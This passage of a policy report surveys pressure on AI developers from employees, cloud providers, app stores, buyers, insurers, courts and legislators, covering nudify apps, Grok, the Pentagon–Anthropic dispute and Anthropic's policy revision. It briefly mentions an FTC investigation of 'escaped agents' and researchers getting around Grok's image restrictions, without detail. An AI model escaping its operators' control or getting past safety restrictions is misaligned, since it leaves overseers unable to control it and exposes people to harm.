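Amodei describes a less public form of the same pressure. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but it is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic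 may name a safety practice when they had another reason for joining.

### Slowing down AI development

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which Altman said had forced the company to pause its own training.

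The signatories included senior figures at the AI companies, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories pressed Washington to act because they believed that no company could slow down alone without falling behind.

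Washington mostly refused to slow AI development. In September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had publicly called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He had also dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

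The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and outside evaluators started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. The July letter probably deserves little credit for either. Its signatories had not asked for evaluators, and the Hugging Face hack and Amodei's September essay are both better explanations. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

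### Why some letters changed nothing

The July letter had far more signatories than the one on a right to warn, yet it produced less that anyone can trace to it. Other large letters have fared similarly:

| Letter | Who had to act | What the signatories got |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | Every leading developer | No pause |
| OpenAI staff on Altman, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Altman's return |
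| Right to warn, June 2024 | AI companies | A hotline at OpenAI, and later some legal protection in California |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | No reported change of policy |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government, with other countries | A voluntary accord, but no agreed tools for pacing |

In *We Will Not Be Divided*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were meanwhile negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The employees addressed the companies that could act, but they were asking them to give up a large customer and had not threatened to resign.

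The number of signatures seems to matter much less than whether one organisation can grant the request and would suffer for refusing. OpenAI's board could reinstate Altman by itself, and it faced losing nearly all its staff. No single company could grant an industry-wide pause, and each had reason to fear that its rivals would carry on if it paused. A government could remove that fear by binding every company, but the Trump administration had little to lose by ignoring employees whose companies were already competing to build the models it wanted.

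Some executives who signed the July letter could have acted without the federal government, at least on a small scale. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees may have influenced the delay more than the letter did, but only people inside Anthropic would know.

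## Cloud providers, app stores, large buyers and insurers

AI companies need computing power, customers and money as well as employees' labour, and whoever supplies these can set conditions. Suppliers have the most influence when a developer has few alternatives, because it will then usually comply. In most countries an iPhone app has to go through Apple's App Store, but a developer can often rent computing power from another cloud company if one turns it away.

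### Cloud services

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out AI models and publish rules on what customers may do with them. Since May 2024, for example, Microsoft has barred American police departments from using its hosted OpenAI models for face recognition.

In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using its face recognition service, and gave existing customers a year to do the same. It also withdrew features for inferring a person's emotions, age or sex. Since 2018 Google has declined to sell general-purpose face recognition. In 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its moratorium on police use of Rekognition.

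Cloud companies add filters too. Microsoft's filter for hosted OpenAI models rates requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale, and blocks the top two steps by default. Customers can make it stricter but need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. A cloud filter can also cover a model whose developer did little to make it safe. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 with a filter on by default nine days after the model's release in January 2025. Customers could opt out of the filter, and anyone could download R1 and run it without one.

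The best-documented case of a provider cutting off a customer followed a newspaper investigation. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services involved. Its terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, but the company said it had not looked at the customer's content, for privacy reasons. It credited the *Guardian*'s reporting. So the ban had little effect until journalists found the breach. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

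| Cloud measure | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Acceptable-use rules | The text, but not how often the company enforces it |
| Approval before access | The application form and criteria, but usually not who applied or who got in |
| Default filters | Anyone with an account can test them, but can't see which other customers have turned them off |
| Cutting off a customer | Usually nothing, unless the company, the customer or a journalist discloses it |

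### Apps that undress people

The Apple and Google app stores both have an unusually clear ban on "nudify" apps, which use AI to remove the clothes from people in photographs. Google's policy explicitly covers apps that "claim to undress people". Apple's *App Review Guidelines* prohibit pornographic material and hidden features, and require apps with user-generated content to filter it and respond to complaints. Apple has experts review every app. Since November 2025 it has required developers to get users' permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI, as 9to5Mac reported.

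Outside investigators keep finding nudify apps. Most of the counts come from the Tech Transparency Project, a research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability. Its first report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, came out in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* covers the second, and the third is *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). In November, Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) described a separate investigation, and AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) gave Apple's response to it.

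| Report in 2026 | What investigators found | What the stores removed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 47 apps on the App Store and 55 on Google Play, with 38 of them in both | Apple removed 28 by its own count, Google 31 |
| April | About 38 apps, 31 of them rated suitable for minors | Apple removed 15, Google seven |
| October | 135 apps that a 13-year-old's account could download | Google suspended some. Neither store gave a total |
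| November | A network of more than 400 apps and websites | Apple removed 19 |

These counts don't show whether the problem grew, because the methods differed. In October the investigators searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that came up for each. Some of the apps they counted were general photo or video editors that didn't block requests to undress someone. That probably explains why the 135 apps had a total of 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, since most users presumably wanted them for other purposes.

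But the stores do act on lists that other people compile. Apple removed about 60% of the apps on the January list and Google about 56%, and Google took down its 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC about its review. Both companies had approved these apps and take up to 30% of what users pay inside them. Their share of the $117 million that the January apps had earned would be up to $35 million, but is probably lower.

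The threat of removal can also change an app directly. On 23 January, four days before the report came out, the Polish developer Bizo Mobile told the Tech Transparency Project that it had strengthened its Android app's filters that day.

Age ratings are a weaker protection because both stores base them on developers' own answers. One app that produced a video of a woman undressing was rated for ages 9 and over on the App Store. In the October test, accounts with parental controls set to an age limit of 13 still got dozens of such apps. Apps that Apple and Google removed from their stores also kept working on phones that already had them.

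The stores have improved their search. In January, an App Store search for "nudify" brought up an advertisement for one of these apps, and in April Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that searches for "nudify" and "undress" still led to them. By October both stores had blocked those two words. The Tech Transparency Project deserves some of the credit, but others also pressed the companies. In May, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined them. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded the removal of 13 apps and accused the stores of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes, as TechSpot reported.

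Apple announced new rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Three days is too little time to draft a policy from nothing, so the request more likely affected when Apple published the rules. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, compared the announcement with the rules. In the announcement, Apple told developers to "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. The rules only add such images to a list of problems that user-generated content can cause, and require the same four protections as before. Developers who fail to fix a violation after notice may lose their place in the store, but MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) had already reported in June that Apple could remove apps without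 a plan to fix such violations.

A second change restates the ban on apps that show reviewers one thing and users another. The network exposed in November used such apps, which looked like ordinary tools and revealed the deepfake generator only after installation. A reviewer who checks an app once before release can't catch this, so a store would have to keep testing apps after approval.

### Apple's private threat to Grok

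In January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Neither company removed them, and critics concluded that the stores were doing nothing.

Apple had acted in private. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* summarises a letter from Apple to the senators that NBC News obtained. Apple told the developers of X and Grok to produce a plan for better moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes didn't go far enough. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved Grok after further changes.

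Apple's letter is good evidence that the company demanded more than the developer first offered. It doesn't show that Apple caused the whole improvement, because regulators in Britain, the EU and California were investigating at the same time and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The fix was also incomplete. NBC later documented dozens of new sexualised images in a month, though far fewer than in January.

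The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that the threat was secret at the time. Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the case what Apple considers an adequate safeguard.

### What customers ask for

Business customers mostly demand protection for their own information. In early 2023 several large banks restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT, and in May Samsung banned such tools after employees pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, with an outside security audit and a promise not to train on customers' data. Cautious buyers were probably the main reason for the product, though OpenAI had already made a similar promise to some business customers in March.

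Many buyers also ask for certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. Anthropic received certification under the standard in January 2025. The certificate shows that an auditor examined the company's procedures, but not that any particular model is safe, and buyers rarely see the full audit.

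Governments can write conditions into purchases without regulating anyone else. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. That December it told agencies to get basic documents from language model suppliers, including acceptable-use policies and model cards. The leading developers already published such documents, so this requirement probably mattered more for smaller suppliers.

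### The Pentagon demands fewer restrictions

A large buyer can use the same power to remove a safeguard. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the later appeals court opinion:

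- In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

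The government ended a contract with Anthropic. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, as Parloff explains for Lawfare. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. She wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the label was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, and the government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, 2026). The ruling still lets the Pentagon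 stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on the other law. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

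Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Lin's order blocks the wider ban, but Anthropic can still lose other customers because of the label. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

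The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about the contract itself. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander would have good reason to worry that a vendor might object mid-operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed that by choosing another supplier. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

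Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, but they do not restrict how the military uses other companies' models, and Google and OpenAI had been negotiating to accept the Pentagon's terms. A developer that wants similar limits now also risks losing customers outside the military.

### Insurance

An insurer could make a developer safer by charging less for a well-tested system or refusing to cover an untested one. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and the record for general-purpose AI is short.

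Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. An exclusion gives a business that uses AI a reason to be careful, but it doesn't specify any test or protection, and it may leave an injured person suing a company that can't pay.

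Other insurers sell cover that depends on testing. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in April 2025 that pays if an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents and repeated outside testing. One of its founders came from Anthropic, which builds AI models, and another from METR, which evaluates them.

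Businesses that sell AI agents have a reason to pass such tests, because a certificate reassures buyers. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have changed a model to satisfy an insurer. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. A developer that expects to bear most of a large loss itself has little reason to let an insurer dictate its safeguards.

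### Challenging a private decision

App stores and cloud companies can act faster than most governments, and across borders. Apple got changes to Grok within weeks, and a new App Store rule applies to developers in nearly every country at once. Outsiders can easily follow changes to the rules, but finding out how the companies apply them is much harder. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* is part of an independent record of rule changes.

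These companies also profit from the models they police. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's business after the 2025 restructuring. A cloud company that stopped carrying its partner's model would lose rental income and reduce the value of its own investment. Owning a stake didn't stop Amazon from reporting the weakness in Fable 5, but it makes a company less likely to refuse to carry a major model. None of the three is known to have dropped one over safety.

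A small developer, by contrast, can lose its business without an independent hearing. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one developer facing expulsion describes replacing Grok with Google's Gemini, rebuilding its moderation team and preparing to add watermarks. Nobody has verified the account, but it suggests how far a developer will go to stay in the store. The developer was asking for guidance on the App Review Board, Apple's own appeals body. Developers in the EU have somewhat better protection. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms, including both app stores, to give reasons for a removal. It also lets the developer take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body's decision doesn't bind the store.

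## Who guards against present harms and who against catastrophe

Apple pressed xAI over Grok because users had already made fake nudes of real women and children. No app store has publicly removed a model because it might help someone build a weapon. Only some actors fit a division in which courts, regulators, app stores and most statutes deal with present harms, while AI companies, evaluation nonprofits and testing institutes deal with catastrophic risk.

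### Twenty-one measures sorted by harm

The table credits each measure to the actor that put it into operation or made someone else do so, even if the idea came from elsewhere. The last column shows whether the measure's text or its maker mainly cites present harm, catastrophic risk or both. The list is a selection of well-documented cases, not a random sample, so the counts are only indicative.

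| Actor | Measure | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois court | Limits on Clearview AI's customers, 2022 | Present |
| FTC | Deletion of Everalbum's face recognition models, 2021 | Present |
| Italian data protection authority | Conditions for ChatGPT's return, 2023 | Present |
| Apple's App Store | Demands for better moderation of Grok, 2026 | Present |
| Microsoft's cloud | Default filters on hosted models | Present |
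| US Congress | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Present |
| California | SB 243 on companion chatbots, 2025 | Present |
| EU | Ban on AI "nudification", 2026 | Present |
| California | SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophe |
| EU | Duties on models with systemic risk, 2025 | Both |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Testing and registration of chatbots, 2023 | Present |
| US Commerce Department | Chip export controls, 2022 | Catastrophe |
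| US Commerce Department | Order on Fable 5, 2026 | Catastrophe |
| OpenAI | Moderation classifier, 2022 | Present |
| Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | Present |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections, 2025 | Catastrophe |
| OpenAI | "High" safeguards in biology, 2025 | Catastrophe |
| Anthropic | Restricted access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Catastrophe |
| METR | Risk reviews inside Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophe |
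| AISI | Tests of OpenAI's biological protections, 2025 | Catastrophe |
| CAISI | Security tests of ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Both |

Eleven of the measures address present harms, eight address catastrophes and two address both. Two entries fit these categories poorly, because China's tests are largely about political content and the chip controls also had a military purpose.

The expectation holds best for courts, regulators, app stores and cloud companies, whose five measures all address present harms. It also holds fairly well for evaluators, although CAISI's security tests count as guarding against both present harms and catastrophe.

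It fits companies less well. Two of their five measures address present harms, and the table probably understates their work on those harms, because their filters for sexual content, hate and self-harm screen ordinary conversations every day.

The balance among statutes depends on how they are counted. Three of the five statutes address present harms and one addresses catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would raise the catastrophe count to three, equal to the present-harm count, once they take effect. Counting every state law on faked intimate images separately would add more than 20 to the present-harm count.

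The Commerce Department is the clearest exception, since it acted twice on catastrophic risk when no one had been injured and no company had consented. The FTC's investigation of escaped agents and the eight states' suits against OpenAI could become exceptions too, but neither has produced a safeguard yet.

### Sexual images made with AI

Four steps took the law from punishing people who share faked nudes to banning the tools that make them:

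| Step | Who originated it | Who built it | Who compelled it | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, from 2019 | Victims and state legislators | Nobody had to build anything | Prosecutors, and victims who sued | Courts, one case at a time |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Teenage victims, their families and two senators | Online platforms | Congress and the FTC | The FTC, mostly through complaints |
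| Limits on Grok, January 2026 | Victims, researchers and journalists | xAI | Regulators, two Asian governments and Apple | Journalists and the nonprofit AI Forensics |
| EU ban, December 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament, with France and Spain | Makers of image tools | The EU's legislators | So far mainly journalists |

Faked pornography of celebrities spread online in late 2017. In July 2019 Virginia extended its criminal ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover faked ones, and that October California let the people depicted sue. More than 20 other states had followed by the end of 2024. These laws applied to the people who made or shared the images, who were often anonymous. They rarely forced a website to remove an image, because a 1996 federal law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

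The TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed that gap. In October 2023 a classmate of a 14-year-old girl in Texas used an AI app to make nude pictures of her, which spread on Snapchat. Senator Ted Cruz said the company removed them only after his office called, months later. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and the House passed it 409 to 2. The Act, which had bipartisan support, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The requirement that platforms remove the images took effect a year later.

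That duty extends to duplicates of a reported image, and the penalty is now $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC wrote to major platforms eight days before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. It also recommended hashing, which turns an image into a short code so that a platform can recognise copies, according to the National Law Review. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to show that they comply, for example by giving each request a tracking number.

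Victims can complain only about images they know exist. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish request counts or response times, so outsiders can't measure its overall effect. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for faked pornography, closed in May 2025, between the House vote and the signing. It blamed a supplier that had cut it off. It is unclear whether the supplier was reacting to the new law. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized other sites that published faked nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

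A mainstream tool can do a lot of harm before anyone files a removal request. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and users on X began using it to undress people in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that the tool produced 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

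Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then restricted it for everyone in places where such images are illegal. As with Apple's threat, the change can't be attributed to any single source of pressure.

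The restrictions did not fully work. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports on 15 January that in Britain, France and Belgium, Grok could still produce images of real people in swimwear. AI Forensics, based in Paris, also found ways around the restrictions.

European officials disagreed about whether they needed a new law. In March the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that existing EU law did not ban AI systems that could make these images. Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission was already investigating X, should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement. Both positions have some merit, because the Act's strictest duties apply to very large platforms. Those duties could have restrained Grok on X, but they would not apply to a small website used only to undress people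 in images.

The push for a ban began during the scandal. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) dates the letter from the 57 members to 15 January. France and Spain championed the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block a wider package of amendments to the AI Act unless it included the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records that Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban began to apply just over 11 months after xAI launched the feature. That is very fast for EU law, largely because the package was already under way when the scandal broke.

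The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) lists three prohibited acts. Nobody may market an AI system in the EU for the purpose of making nudified images, market one without reasonable measures to prevent them, or use one to make them. The second prohibition matters most for general-purpose tools like Grok, because their makers can no longer defend themselves by blaming users for the misuse. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how these apps reach users through their services (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

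Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent. When reporters uploaded an AI-generated picture to ten sites, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

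That test doesn't prove that any site broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. A test with a real person's photograph would show whether a site broke the law, but using one without consent would repeat the abuse. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for tests on photographs that people donate for the purpose, or giving regulators full access to the sites' processing.

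Bans on tools also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Minnesota passed such a ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes about free speech and has no sympathy for nudify apps, thinks the law is so broad that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

### Why biological misuse took another route

By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI built the 2025 protections against biological misuse before anyone had identified a victim, filed a lawsuit or passed a statute that required them. The pressure to do so came mostly from the companies' own frameworks, and AISI and CAISI did some of the verification.

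A victim gives politicians a case they can describe in a sentence and reporters a person to interview, as the girl in Texas did for Cruz and the press. Some legislators are victims themselves. In October the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps*, 2026).

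Victims can also sue. American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered, or will imminently suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic shares that fear with everyone else and can't meet this test.

Existing law helped too. Virginia had already criminalized sharing intimate images and only had to extend that law. Making a biological weapon was also a crime long before ChatGPT, but no statute specified how reliably a developer's chatbot had to refuse to help.

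Weapons risks take more expertise to judge than present harms do, and more of the evidence is secret. Anyone can recognise a faked nude, but it may take a virologist to judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. Developers also withhold the most informative test results because publishing them could help attackers. Journalists and judges therefore have little to work with. The Commerce Department is an exception because export law lets it act on a threat to national security before anyone is harmed, and its officials can see evidence that the public can't.

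### Measures that serve both ends

Developers already use classifiers against both present harms and catastrophic ones, such as sexual content and weapons advice. Incident reporting could also cover both, but a form designed for one kind of harm can easily miss the other. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which would not normally include a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Under SB 243, operators must separately tell a state office, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The EU's reporting duty is broader because its definition of a serious incident includes both serious harm to one person's health and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

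### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Critics of the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, including Timnit Gebru, argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. According to the abstract, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes, the headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

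This is good evidence of what the public worries about shortly after reading a headline. It is weaker evidence of how months of news coverage affect those worries, and it does not directly show how legislators or funders divide their time and money.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who want public pressure on AI companies may do better by focusing on present harms. This could be one reason the laws on sexual images drew large majorities while frontier bills faced vetoes and amendments.

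California's record is also evidence against the idea that work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms crowd each other out. Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025, and neither bill seems to have displaced the other on the legislative calendar.

The argument that work on catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms is stronger for organisations with a fixed staff. A tester who spends a month on biological weapons can't spend it on discrimination in hiring, even if the public worries about both. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

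## Which safeguards lasted and which were withdrawn

In February 2025, the British government removed bias from the agenda of its testing institute, which continued to test models for other dangers. This was a partial rollback, where a rollback means weakening, delaying, repealing or abandoning a measure after its adoption.

### Measuring durability

A simple way to compare sources is to divide each source's rollbacks by the months its measures were in force. The count for each measure runs from the date it takes effect to its first rollback, or to 5 December 2026 if there has been none.

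| Measure | In force | Months | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026 | 29 | 1 | 0.034 |
| President Biden's AI order | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | 15 | 1 | 0.067 |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SB 53 has a perfect record, but the pledge and the order also had perfect records at 11 months. Suppose that SB 53 were really as fragile as the pledge, with a 1 in 29 risk of rollback each month. Its chance of lasting this long would be

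e^(−11/29) ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

A law as fragile as Biden's order would still have a 48% chance of lasting 11 months, so the law's survival so far is very little evidence that it is durable. It would have to last about 87 months, until the spring of 2033, before the chance of a law as fragile as the pledge lasting that long fell to 5%.

This calculation assumes that the risk of withdrawal is the same every month, which is clearly wrong for executive orders. The risk to Biden's order was fairly low while he was president and very high on the day he left.

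### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language and rewrote most of the policy:

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model whose protections aren't ready | Anthropic won't train or deploy it | Anthropic makes no general promise to wait |
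| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by hostile states | Stronger security required at higher capability levels | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A case that the risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A set of security and monitoring projects, once a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
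| Public account of the risks | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Plans for later models | Required protections for two levels ahead | A public Roadmap of goals that aren't binding |

The new policy also no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old version had listed as a capability under assessment. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. Anthropic later withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

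Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models came out before such studies finished. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

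Anthropic's argument for the change was that if it paused and careless rivals didn't, the rivals would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise before the promise had required it to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main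 remaining worries are that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding transparency.

The pledge was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. If that counts as the first rollback, the pledge lasted only 13 months, and its rollback rate rises to 0.077 a month, worse than that of Biden's order.

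Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, and it later let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it narrowed the new version's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and it now has to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The July version was still current on 2 December.

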